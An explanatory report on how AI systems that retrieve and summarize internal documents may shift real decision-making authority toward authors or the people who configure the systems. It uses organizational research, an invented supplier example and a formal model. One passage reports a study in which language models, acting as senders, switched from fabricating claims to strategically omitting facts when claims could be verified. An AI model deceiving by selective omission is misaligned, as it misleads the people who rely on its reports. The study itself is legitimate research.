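# How AI reading of internal documents shifts power to the people who write them

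## How AI systems came to read documents for organizations

Managers, ministers and boards base many of their decisions on memos, reports and briefings written by staff. In the past few years, AI systems have taken over part of the reading. They search an organization's files, condense what they find into a few paragraphs and sometimes start on the work that follows, often before anyone responsible has opened the original document. This raises the question of whether the people who write the documents gain influence over the outcome when a machine reads first.

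Here, an *author* is the person or unit that writes a document others will rely on. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with the formal right to decide. An *AI reader* is an AI system that finds, summarizes or acts on documents for a decision-maker.

In *Hachette's CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a 'worse C-suite'* (Birchall, 2026), David Meadvin, a former Senate speechwriter who now advises executives, says that junior staff have always written summaries for their bosses. A junior aide, though, gets through a few dozen pages a day and usually knows who wrote them and why. An AI system can read thousands of pages in minutes, but its only information about the author is what the files contain.

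### Five steps from document to decision

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company that makes kitchen appliances needs a new supplier of electric motors, and two firms have bid. The operations team writes a 40-page memo in favour of Supplier A, with test results, notes from site visits and a delivery schedule. The finance department writes a one-page dissent, which says that Supplier A has a large loan due next year. Finance would rather pay more for Supplier B than risk losing the supply of motors halfway through the contract. The executive who must choose doesn't have time to read either document, so she asks the company's AI reader for a briefing and receives a half-page summary.

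Between the two documents and her signature lie five steps:

1. Writing. Operations and finance each choose what to put in, what to leave out, and in which order and words.
2. Retrieval. The system picks, from a large store, the passages it will read for the question. The store also holds old contracts, emails and minutes, and the finance note has to compete with all of them.
3. Weighing. The passages disagree. The system's output can favour one side, report both or blend them into something neither department wrote.
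4. Summary. Forty-one pages become half a page. The briefing might keep finance's preference for Supplier B and lose the loan, which was the reason for it.
5. Decision or action. The executive signs, asks a further question or opens the originals. In some companies the system goes on to prepare the order itself.

Information lost at an early step is hard to notice at a later one. If retrieval misses the finance note, the briefing omits its objections, and the executive reading it can't tell that anyone objected.

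### Language models, retrieval and agents

Nearly every AI reader is built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They then train it further to follow instructions, such as a request for a summary. A language model can use a company's files only if other software puts their text into its input, which has a size limit. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed limits from 128,000 to one million tokens for the models it offered civil servants in early 2025. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the lowest limit was about 96,000 words, enough for both supplier documents several times over but far too little for a company's whole archive.

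Retrieval fills that gap. A public record of one working system, the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* (2025), describes the procedure. The software cuts each document that a user uploads into chunks. A second, smaller model turns every chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software first classifies the request (a search, say, or a summary), and then fetches the chunks that match. A common way to score the match, and the one the department used, is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding *q* and a passage with embedding *p*, it is

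cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

which comes to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and to 0 when they have nothing in common. The department's team set a threshold of 0.65, which it called high, to keep irrelevant passages out. The language model then writes its answer from the chunks that got through, with citations to the documents.

The model weighs the passages as it composes its answer, not in a separate component. This is one reason the weighing is harder to inspect than retrieval, where each passage at least has a score.

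Much of a document's content can be lost before any of this starts. DSIT's version of the tool converted every file to plain text and ignored images, and DSIT warned that headings, tables and footnotes might be lost in the conversion. If the finance department had put its case against Supplier A in a chart, a tool of that kind would have missed it.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file search, a calendar or a purchasing form. The model's output names a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent may only do research. For decisions, the important difference is between systems that only summarize and systems that also act. If a system only gives the executive a half-page summary, she can still open the finance note before anything happens. A system that acts might draft the contract with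 Supplier A, book the kick-off meeting and turn down Supplier B before she reads the note. If the note then changed her mind, she would have to undo those steps.

Many uses fall in between, with the system preparing a step and a person approving it. The software company Salesforce describes one in detail in *How Does the Agentic Enterprise Really Work?*, though this is a vendor's account of its own products. Stephanie Losee had managed people there for three months when she found that their performance evaluations were due in 48 hours. She asked Slackbot, an assistant built into the company's messaging system, to collect a year of feedback on each employee from documents and message channels, including conversations from before she arrived. A second agent drafted the evaluations, and she edited them. The work took eight hours in total; in her previous job, she had spent as much as 20 hours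 on a single employee. Salesforce adds that the agent handled the process and paperwork for 95% of promotions in its last cycle, while people still decided who was promoted.

Losee made the judgments, but the raw material came from colleagues' messages, most of them presumably written with no evaluation in mind. She also couldn't check the draft against her own memory for the months before she joined. In such a system, everyone who posts in a channel supplies source material, whether they know it or not.

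### How common the practice is

The most quoted figure comes from Fresh, a British company that sells intranet software. Its *AI Is Rewriting Your CEO's Messages and Most Companies Don't Know It* (May 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 professionals in the UK and the United States. Among employees, 28% said they first learn company news through AI, more than named the intranet, emails from leadership or word of mouth. Only 12% said they read internal communications in full, and 88% used AI to summarize them.

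These numbers need some care because Fresh has a commercial interest in the subject. Enterprise Times, a trade publication, noted that the full report was not available with the release. The release gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of recipients among the 1,000 respondents, who included people who write internal communications for a living. Although 28% is the largest single share, most employees still hear the news some other way first. In *AI: the ghost in the corporate machine*, Fresh's product director, Bowman (2026), describes the 88% as the share who have ever used AI to condense such messages, with only a little over half doing so routinely.

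The survey also concerns messages from leaders to staff, whereas decisions depend more on the documents that staff send to leaders. Evidence on those documents comes from a survey of more than 500 leaders in the US and UK by the training firm General Assembly and the coaching firm EZRA. In *Leaders use AI mainly for routine tasks, survey finds*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 68% used AI to summarize documents and 69% to search for information, the two middle steps of the supplier example. Birchall reports more extensive use by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who has agents digest his inbox and prepare him for meetings.

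Economists at central banks and universities found more modest use of AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Time spent may understate AI's influence, however, because a half-page briefing takes a minute to read and may replace an afternoon with the original documents.

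AI systems that act have spread more slowly than those that summarize. In October 2026, Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reported that, of 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies, 67% used agents to complete tasks or run workflows and 17% let agents act autonomously. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

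### The British government's AI readers

The UK government has documented its AI tools unusually well, and it is a relevant case because British ministers base their decisions largely on written submissions from officials, traditionally delivered in a red dispatch box. In January 2024 Burghart (2024), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in *Ministers' Private Offices* that his private office and those of the country's two most senior civil service managers had a tool called Red Box Copilot. Trade press reports such as UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service* described the later version, Redbox, as a way to question and summarize the thousands of documents that go into ministers' boxes.

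By February 2025 some 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and DSIT were using Redbox, and it processed 7,000 documents that month. In October 2025 the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Redbox, announced that it was closing the tool, which more than 6,000 officials had used by then. AI reading had become part of ordinary office software, and *Building better government*, the team's account, says Redbox closed because Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were now widely available across departments.

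The trade department had meanwhile built its own version from the same code. Its trial in early 2025 was small, with about 200 people and 50 active users a day. The department acknowledged that Redbox's outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process", even though people made the final choice. That version outlived the original. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) recount in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that the department renamed it DBT Assist and replaced the blank chat window with tools for particular jobs. The tool has kept that name, although the department has since changed its own (Apolitical, *DBT Assist*). One of the new tools, the Submissions Checker, reads on the author's behalf, testing the argument and evidence of a draft before it goes to a minister.

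AI use across the civil service remains patchy. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) cites a union survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers. Nearly two in three had used AI themselves, and nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks. About 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week.

### Three claims about who gains

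The claim under test is that AI reading shifts power to authors. An AI builds its briefing from the words, order and emphasis of the documents it reads, and a decision-maker who sees only the briefing has little to correct it with. The executive keeps the right to choose a supplier, but real authority, meaning effective control over the choice, shifts towards whoever wrote the text that the briefing follows. In the example, that would probably be operations, which wrote 40 pages, though a finance department that knew how to write for an AI might have more influence with one page. Advice on writing for AI is already available. In Inside Telecom's interview *Is AI Rewriting Internal Communications Before Employees Ever Read Them?*, Bowman recommends that communicators assume an AI will summarize their most important messages, and open with what the message means and requires. There is nothing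 dishonest in this, but an author with worse motives could open a message the same way.

A rival claim is that AI reading weakens authors, because more of what they write gets read and checked. Few executives read all 40 pages of a memo. Many read the first page, which operations also wrote, and trusted the rest. An AI reader can read the whole memo, find the finance note in a folder the executive never opens, and compare the promised delivery dates with the supplier's record. Authors who relied on nobody reaching page 31 would then lose power. DSIT reported that users valued Redbox for what they called "impossible" tasks, such as sifting masses of information across many documents. The Incubator for AI is testing another tool, Scout, to help find risks in the hundreds of project documents that reviewers of major government projects must work through.

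The other rival claim is that power goes to whoever configures the AI reader. Someone at the trade department had to choose the model and the threshold of 0.65. At Salesforce, a customer help agent was mixing up password-reset instructions for several products. The staff who ran it fixed the problem by instructing it to ask a clarifying question first, and the people who wrote the help pages had no part in the change. In the supplier example, the IT team might decide whether the AI reader may search finance's folders at all, and a single line in its standing instructions could require every briefing to open with the strongest objection. Some designs don't concentrate this control. DSIT, for example, kept its own instructions to the models to a minimum and let each user pick the model.

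The three claims lead to different predictions, so evidence can distinguish between them. If finance rewrites its note without adding a fact and the briefing shifts towards Supplier B, authors have gained power. If executives with an AI reader catch errors in the operations memo that they used to miss, authors have lost power. If the same two documents yield a different recommendation whenever the IT team changes a setting, the IT team holds the power. All three claims could be true at once, in different organizations or at different steps of the same decision.

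## What studies of organizations found about control of information

Researchers studied how authors influence decisions long before software could summarize a memo. They examined how firms made large purchases, interviewed officials and ran experiments on what people pass on to their superiors. Much of this work supports the idea that controlling information brings influence. Some of it suggests that this influence is limited, because readers often know who wrote a report and can ask questions.

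### Uncertainty absorption

The central concept is *uncertainty absorption*, James March and Herbert Simon's term for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence (*Organizations*, 1993; first published in 1958).

Suppose an engineer in the operations team runs 200 of Supplier A's motors for a month. Nine fail, six of them in the same hot test chamber. Instead of sending the head of operations the whole log, the engineer writes that the motors are reliable under normal conditions. The head of operations then puts "reliable" on the first page of a memo to an executive. The memo omits the doubts about what counts as normal and whether the chamber was faulty. The executive can accept or reject the word "reliable", but she has nothing to check it against.

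The engineer gains influence without trying to. Everyone higher up treats the judgment as a fact, and anyone who wants to dispute it must find the log and know how to read it. This influence is greatest when the evidence is technical, or when only one person saw what happened.

Every large organization needs some of this, because its managers can't read every log. *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), a review for the US Army, includes a chapter on the process by Huber and Richard Daft. They distinguish summarizing, which shortens a message and keeps its meaning, from modification, which changes the meaning by accident or on purpose. The staff who summarize and route messages need some discretion to keep up with the work, which also lets them alter or delay messages. Huber cites two studies in which senders held back messages that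 would have had less impact if delivered early.

One of Huber's examples of summarizing is cutting a multi-page report down to its recommendations, which is also a case of uncertainty absorption. The recipient sees only the short version, so she can't easily tell whether it is a faithful summary or a modification.

Small changes to a message can add up to reverse its meaning as it passes through several people. Huber repeats a story from the Vietnam War about a hamlet that American soldiers burned in 1967. Division headquarters had told the brigade never to burn hamlets. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought there were any Viet Cong there, and the company commander ordered the troops to burn it.

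This is a single anecdote, memorable because it ended so badly. It also involves orders sent down the hierarchy, whereas a supplier memo travels up. Huber also notes that researchers had done very little work on successful summaries, perhaps because accuracy is a less exciting finding than distortion. The older literature therefore explains when distortion happens better than it shows how often ordinary summaries go wrong.

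### Computer purchases in an English firm

The best-known field study of information control is Andrew Pettigrew's, of four decisions to buy computers in a large English organization between 1957 and 1968. *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (1975) describes several manufacturers competing for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Gatekeepers, the members of the firm who controlled the flow of information about the purchase, could shape the outcome to suit their own position in the firm's politics.

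Pettigrew published an earlier paper on the research in 1972. Its main result, according to *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (Markus and Pfeffer, 1981), was that a man well placed in the firm's flow of information was able to influence a computer purchase in favour of the option he preferred.

A gatekeeper can influence a decision without lying. Few directors in the 1960s could have compared rival computers for themselves. Someone who met the salesmen, read the technical proposals and then reported to the directors could choose which strengths of each machine to mention and which faults to emphasize. The directors kept the formal authority to buy, but the gatekeeper held much of the real authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole later modeled this distinction mathematically.

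Pettigrew also found that the manufacturers had unequal access to the firm's power structure and differed in how well they understood it. A salesman who knew whose report the directors relied on would know whom to spend his time on. With an AI reader, he would need to know how the system finds and weighs passages, and an outside supplier could learn that as easily as an employee could.

The study followed one firm for 11 years, long enough to see how its politics carried over from one purchase to the next. But one firm isn't enough to tell how common such gatekeepers are. The effect of a gatekeeper's control of information is also hard to separate from the effect of his other advantages. A manager who deals with every manufacturer probably knows more about computers than his colleagues, and the directors may trust him. They might have followed his advice even if they had read all the proposals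 themselves.

### Information control against personal factors

Dawes, Lee and Dowling (1998) later tried to separate these sources of influence in business purchases. Their study, *Information Control and Influence in Emergent Buying Centers*, covered firms that had recently bought an expensive and complex technological product. A buying centre is the group of people who take part in such a purchase, whatever their job titles. They asked how much of a member's influence came from controlling information, how much from the member's own attributes, and how much from the organization's structure, such as how decentralized its decisions and how formal its procedures were.

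Personal factors affected influence most. Control of information mattered less, as did decentralization and formality. If the same holds for the appliance company, an executive who respects the finance director's judgment might give one page from him more weight than 40 pages from operations.

This is the most direct evidence against a strong version of the claim about authors, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because the two sources of influence are hard to separate. Colleagues bring information to people they respect, and being well informed also earns respect. Comparing influential and less influential members after a purchase can't fully establish whether the information or the respect came first.

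It is also uncertain whether the ranking would hold if an AI read the documents for the executive. Personal factors can influence her only if she knows whose argument she is reading. If a briefing says "some concerns exist about Supplier A's debt" without naming the finance director who raised them, his standing counts for less and the wording of his note counts for more, unless he makes the case to her in person.

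### What people leave out when they report upwards

Pettigrew's gatekeeper held an unusual position, but filtering information is common. After extensive interviews with administrators, the economist Anthony Downs concluded in 1966 that officials distort what they pass up the hierarchy, exaggerating what is favourable to themselves and playing down what is not.

Interviews alone are weak evidence for this, since people may misremember or flatter themselves. In a laboratory, an experimenter knows what information each participant received and can compare it with what that person passed on. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published experiments of this type on information filtering in 1974. Huber counts them among the laboratory studies that strongly support Downs's conclusion, and lists half a dozen field studies that also support it. The distortions in this research ranged from changing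 a message's format to dropping the message or replacing it with an incorrect one.

Field research by O'Reilly and Roberts, together with earlier work by others, found that people altered messages more when they distrusted the receiver's motives. The amount of distortion also varied with how much influence they thought the receiver had and with their own hopes of promotion. In the supplier example, an engineer who distrusts the head of operations is more likely to leave out the nine failed motors.

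People also withhold bad news when they have nothing to gain by it. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. An experimenter interrupted each of 36 participants during a dummy task to announce that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some news. Some heard that the news was good, others that it was bad. The experimenters then left, and the absent participant, who was really an actor, arrived. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% also said so, but only 26% of those who had heard it was bad revealed this, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

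In a follow-up experiment two years later, participants met either the person the news was about or a neutral third party. When they met the third party, 85% said whether the news was good or bad. When they met the person concerned, everyone passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. The reluctance to share bad news therefore seems to depend on facing the person it will hurt.

This could work in favour of AI readers. An engineer doesn't need to spare a machine's feelings, so he might record failures in a project file that he would hesitate to report to his boss. But he also knows that his boss will read the briefing.

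Head and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which about three dozen undergraduates played middle managers who had to tell their subordinates whether the company had approved their budget requests. They could use a meeting, a memo or a telephone call. They showed no clear preference for good news, but for bad news they chose a meeting significantly more often than the alternatives. The result may not apply to reports from staff, because the students were playing a role and the news went from managers to subordinates. If it does, bad news is less likely than good news to exist in writing, and an AI that searches the company's files will tend to miss it.

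How superiors behave also affects what subordinates tell them. *Why Do Subordinates Lie to Their Superiors?* (Hubbell, 2000), a dissertation, reviews a 1986 study by Fulk and Mani. When superiors withheld information, their subordinates withheld and distorted more in return, and when superiors communicated often, so did subordinates. An executive who relies on automated briefings may talk to her departments less. Based on these findings, they would then share less with her, which would weaken every summary built on their documents.

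People also distort messages when they have nothing to gain. In a 1958 review of psychological research that Huber draws on, Donald Campbell found that people shift a message towards what they have heard before and towards their own attitudes. To make an account coherent, they drop remembered details that no longer fit and make up others to fill obvious gaps. Even a chain of people with no stake in the supplier decision would therefore lose or change some of the evidence.

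### Readers who expect a slant

If everyone knows that departments slant their reports, readers can allow for it. Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck studied this problem in 1961 in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*. One experiment tested whether people who estimate costs and sales implicitly assume biased pay-offs, where an error in one direction would hurt them more than an error in the other. A sales forecaster, for instance, may estimate low because they expect more trouble from a missed target than from an easy one. The other experiment tested the effect of biased and unbiased pay-offs directly.

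A slant that comes from a known incentive is predictable, and a reader can correct for a predictable slant. Let *c* be the true figure and *b* the author's slant, so that the report gives *r* = *c* + *b*. A reader who expects a slant of *e* subtracts it and works with

*r* − *e* = *c* + (*b* − *e*)

The remaining error is *b* − *e*, the part of the slant the reader didn't expect. If she guesses the slant exactly, the author gains nothing from it.

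Suppose operations forecast delivery times for three earlier contracts, and the goods arrived two, three and four weeks later than forecast. The forecasts were three weeks too early on average, so when operations forecasts in the new memo that motors will arrive in eight weeks, the executive plans for 11. She can make this correction without knowing anything about motors, as long as she knows who made the forecast and how that person's earlier forecasts turned out.

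The correction has limits even for a well-informed reader. If a new head of operations honestly forecasts eight weeks, the executive will still read it as 11. An author who expects the correction can promise five weeks so that the executive plans for eight. Discounting also works much better on numbers than on omissions. The executive may suspect that operations has left something out without knowing that nine motors failed.

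Discounting therefore does most to limit the power people gain from slanted writing when the same people deal with each other repeatedly and can check forecasts against results. It helps much less with a one-off choice between two suppliers based on technical claims.

### Systems that go around the summarizers

In the 1970s, computers were already changing who controlled information inside companies. Markus and Pfeffer describe Golden Triangle, a chemical and energy company in the American Midwest with annual sales above $3 billion. Its four operating groups had considerable autonomy, and their accountants reported to the managers of their own divisions. The accountants stored transaction records however they liked and sent headquarters only summaries in a standard format.

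In 1975 the company began introducing a new financial system in its largest division. Accountants now had to enter each transaction under a 24-digit code in a database that headquarters could open directly, and the software produced the summaries. Problems began at once and remained about four years later. Markus and Pfeffer argue that staff resist a system when the distribution of power it implies conflicts with the existing one. The divisional accountants had decided what headquarters saw, and the database threatened to end that.

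The case supports the rival claim that machine reading weakens authors, because a reader who can see the raw records depends less on the people who used to summarize them. But a coded transaction leaves far less room for framing than a 40-page memo does. An AI that reads the whole operations memo is still reading what operations chose to write. To weaken the authors as the accounting database did, it would also need access to the engineer's test log.

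Markus and Pfeffer also lend some support to the claim that power goes to whoever configures the system. People pay attention to what a system measures and tend to ignore what it leaves out, so Markus and Pfeffer expect competition over its design. They think the people who control the key design choices determine the system's impact. They offered their cases as illustrations, because the data for a quantitative test did not yet exist.

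A system can strengthen its owners even when they barely use it. The managers of Polaris, the US Navy's missile programme, adopted a sophisticated scheduling method called PERT and became known for brilliant management. This reputation helped keep other agencies from interfering. According to Markus and Pfeffer, the managers made many of the critical decisions without such techniques. A recommendation in an AI briefing could gain authority in a similar way, because it may look like the result of neutral analysis even if most of its wording came from operations.

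### What human readers know about authors

An executive who has worked with the head of operations for years knows things that aren't in the memo. She may remember the late deliveries and know that he recommended Supplier A before the tests began or that his bonus depends on an early start to production. This knowledge affects how she reads the word "reliable".

The executive can also question the head of operations. Huber ranks ways of communicating by their capacity to change someone's understanding, from conversation in person to telephone calls, documents addressed to a particular person and, last, unaddressed documents. In conversation, a listener can check at once whether she has understood, and can take in tone and facial expression as well as words. If the executive asks how many motors failed and the head of operations hesitates, she learns something she would not have learned from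 any version of the memo. Observational studies have repeatedly found that managers prefer live exchanges like this.

Concern about losing these cues predates language models. Huber reviews early research that found email gave recipients little information about a sender's social context, including the sender's position in the organization. Huber expected this to do little harm when messages were clear and routine, but thought it could be a problem when managers had to interpret ambiguous events. This was largely conjecture at the time.

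If the files include earlier forecasts, an AI reader could find a history of poor ones more reliably than a busy executive would. The bonus and the early preference for Supplier A are less likely to appear in any document it can search. Even if they did, the model would still need to treat the memo's claims more cautiously because of them, which language models don't necessarily do.

Human readers don't always use their advantages either. In a large organization, the executive may never have met the person who wrote a report. She can still call the head of operations after reading an AI briefing, but she needs a reason to. In the research Huber reviews, organizations start to look for more information only when they recognize a problem and expect the search to be worth the effort. Downs thought the warning signals had to be loud and come from several sources. If a half-page briefing leaves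 out the finance department's objection, she gets no such signal from it.

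## When control passes to the author: a formal model

An executive whose briefing contains no warning will probably approve what it recommends. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models when such approval leaves the real choice to a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It gives the example of a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

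Information connects the two kinds of authority. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and their interests are not too far apart, overruling him would mean guessing. So she approves his proposal and keeps only the formal right to decide.

### How the model works

A decision-maker can choose one of at least three projects, or none. A subordinate investigates them and makes a recommendation. At the start all the projects look alike, and for each person at least one would be very bad, so neither will choose blindly. The result depends on four quantities:

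- *E* is the probability that the decision-maker finds out for herself what each project is worth.
- *e* is the probability that the subordinate finds out.
- *B* is her gain from the project that is best for her.
- α (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. If she approves the subordinate's favourite project, she gains α*B* on average.

In the supplier example, α = 0.6 could mean that operations' favourite supplier is also the best one for the company 60% of the time and worth nothing to the company otherwise.

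Learning is all or nothing, and more effort buys a better chance of success. After the investigation, the subordinate shows the decision-maker whichever part of his findings he likes, and she decides. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E*, she knows what the projects are worth, picks the best one and gains *B*, whatever he recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only he knows. He recommends his favourite, she approves it, and she gains α*B* on average.
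- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, nothing happens and the gain is zero.

Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The subordinate has real authority, meaning he controls the outcome, only when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

An uninformed decision-maker can sometimes protect herself. Aghion and Tirole note that if one project would lose the company money and the subordinate can prove what he has found, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out that project. Similarly, the executive could refuse to sign with any motor supplier until she has seen its accounts. She wouldn't need to know which bidder is in debt, but she would need to realize that debt matters, and she wouldn't learn that from a briefing that omits the finance department's objection.

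### The supplier decision in numbers

Suppose the right supplier is worth 100 to the company, α is 0.6 and *e* is 0.8. These numbers are only illustrative, and *e* stays fixed for now. An executive who reads some of the documents and asks a few questions might have an even chance of finding out which supplier is better, so *E* is 0.5. Her expected gain is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 74

and operations controls the choice with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

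An AI reader could raise or lower *E*. If its summary of the operations memo replaces her reading and her questions, *E* might fall to 0.1. If it checks the memo against independent sources, *E* might rise to 0.8.

| How the executive learns about the suppliers | *E* | Expected gain | Operations' real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reading and questions | 0.5 | 74 | 0.40 |
| Summary of the memo only | 0.1 | 53.2 | 0.72 |
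| AI check of independent sources | 0.8 | 89.6 | 0.16 |

The shift in power is separate from the harm to the company. If operations wanted exactly what the company wanted (α = 1), the company would lose only 8 instead of 20.8 when *E* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but operations' real authority would still rise from 0.40 to 0.72.

Holding *e* at 0.8 overstates the benefit of checking. In the model, the head of operations investigates until a little more effort costs him as much as it brings:

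(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

Here *b* is his gain from getting his own way, and *g*′(*e*) is the disutility of a little extra effort. The more likely the executive is to find out for herself and overrule him, the less he gains from investigating, so he investigates less.

The size of this effect depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. If it rises with the square of *e*, then *e* is proportional to 1 − *E*. Starting from *e* = 0.8 at *E* = 0.5, raising *E* to 0.8 reduces *e* to 0.32, and the company's gain is 83.8 instead of 89.6. When *E* drops to 0.1, operations investigates as hard as it can (*e* = 1), and the gain is 64 instead of 53.2. The company still gains more with checking than with the summary, but the difference is smaller. The gap in operations' real authority is wider, with 0.06 under checking and 0.90 under the summary. Over part of the range, the executive even loses by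 knowing more. Raising *E* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the gain from 74.6 to 74, because the drop in operations' effort outweighs what she learns.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model in a laboratory with cost functions of this shape. Pairs of participants chose how much effort to put into finding out what the projects were worth, and the one in charge could give the other the right to decide. The model's main predictions were right in direction, but people responded to authority more strongly than it predicts. Those in control would have earned more by putting in less effort. Between 30% and 50% of subordinates put in none, although a little effort cost almost nothing and was nearly always worthwhile. If employees react the same way, an AI reader that often causes recommendations to be overruled could discourage authors more than the calculation above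 suggests.

The participants were also reluctant to give up control. They handed over the decision only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their expected earnings. An executive might be just as reluctant if someone proposed letting operations choose the supplier. Nobody has to propose this when she relies on a summary, because she keeps the right to decide and loses only the knowledge she needs to use it.

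### When AI reading raises *E*

Whether AI reading strengthens or weakens an author depends mainly on how it affects *E*. A summary of the operations memo doesn't raise *E*, because the memo contains only what operations chose to include. *E* rises if the AI finds independent evidence, such as the finance note, the engineer's test log or delivery records from earlier contracts, any of which could give the executive grounds to overrule operations.

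Some cases lie in between. An AI that reads all 40 pages may find that the delivery schedule on page 31 contradicts a site visit described on page 12. The executive then learns something from operations' text that operations never meant to tell her. The model excludes such slips because the subordinate in it controls exactly what he reveals.

A summary lowers *E* when it replaces something better, such as the finance note the executive would have read or the phone call she would have made. In the model, she chooses how hard to investigate, and she investigates less when she expects the subordinate to know a lot and to share her interests. A fluent summary of a weak memo could lead her to expect both. The model also assumes she can tell whether she knows enough to decide. After reading a confident half-page summary, she may wrongly think she does, and then she has no reason to demand proof.

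Authors can also affect how easily others check their work. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who holds information that would make the boss's own investigation easier. His average gain when she picks her favourite project is β*b*, where β is the counterpart of α. He shares the information only if β is greater than *e*, that is, if he gains more from her becoming informed than from the chance to get his own way. With *e* = 0.8 and β = 0.6, operations would rather keep the test log to itself. Even an AI reader with permission to search every folder won't find the log if operations never saved it there.

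Authors are under some pressure to disclose when their claims are easy to check. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, draw on earlier game theory to explain why. When evidence is easy to provide and verify, readers become suspicious of silence, so senders reveal more. When verification is difficult or sometimes impossible, silence might be innocent, and senders can go on withholding. The researchers had language models play senders and receivers in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The receiver had limited resources for checking claims, and a sender caught lying about a checkable fact was penalized. When claims were verifiable, the senders shifted from fabricating claims to omitting facts. An AI reader that checks every statement in the operations memo could therefore confirm them all and still miss the nine failed motors.

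An author can also plan around a check he can predict. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who makes one recommendation to someone who may also consult an AI. The recipient takes a weighted average of her own prior estimate and the advice she receives. Suppose the executive expects delivery in 12 weeks, the AI also forecasts 12, and she gives equal weight to her estimate, the AI's forecast, and the figure from operations. If operations wants her to plan for 10 weeks, it can promise 6, because (12 + 12 + 6)/3 = 10.

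The trick works perfectly only if operations knows whether she will consult the AI. If she doesn't consult it, she averages 12 and 6 and plans for nine weeks. In the model, the adviser gets exactly the decision he wants when the reader always consults the AI or never does. He misses when he can't tell which she will do, or can only partly predict what the AI will recommend. Routinely consulting the AI therefore isn't enough to weaken an author. This result assumes that the reader treats the promise of six weeks as sincere and that the AI only offers another estimate. If the AI found that three earlier promises of six weeks had all ended in late deliveries, the promise would be much less believable.

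Workload and deadlines also affect *E*. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to give a boss more subordinates than she can supervise closely, because her lack of time makes it believable that she won't overrule good work. If a company uses the time saved by AI reading to put more departments under the same executive, *E* for any one decision may not rise. They also find that a boss investigates less when a decision is urgent. An author whose proposal suits him better than her might therefore want to submit it late, although the lateness could make her suspicious. Late submission becomes less useful if an AI reader can check a supplier's accounts in a few minutes, but if it can only summarize the memo in that time, the executive can still sign on time without having checked anything.

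### Who holds real authority when the AI makes the recommendation

In the calculations so far, operations made the recommendation and the AI only passed it on. An AI reader can also supply the options itself. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to such systems. It concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

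Who holds control depends on whether the AI has aims of its own. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as carrying out a wealth manager's instructions, with no interests of its own. On that view, any control the AI seems to have belongs to the people who wrote its instructions and the documents it reads. If the AI has a consistent bias that nobody chose, such as a preference for longer documents, an author who learns of it can benefit.

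Competition between authors can limit what any one of them gains. *Behavioural feasible set* cites 1999 work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates supply selective information but that rivalry between them keeps this in check, because the losing side can appeal. Finance's one-page dissent can provide this check in the supplier decision, but only if the objection and its reasons reach the executive, or if finance learns what the briefing recommended in time to protest.

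### The cost of trying to sway decisions

The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model gains control by learning about the projects, but employees also spend time on persuasion that produces no knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, examined the losses from influence activities, which are attempts by members of an organization to sway its decisions for their own benefit. The direct loss is the time people spend working out what is on the agenda, polishing their credentials and deciding what to report. The decisions that follow may also be worse. Organizations lose out from their defences against lobbying too, such as rules they wouldn't otherwise want.

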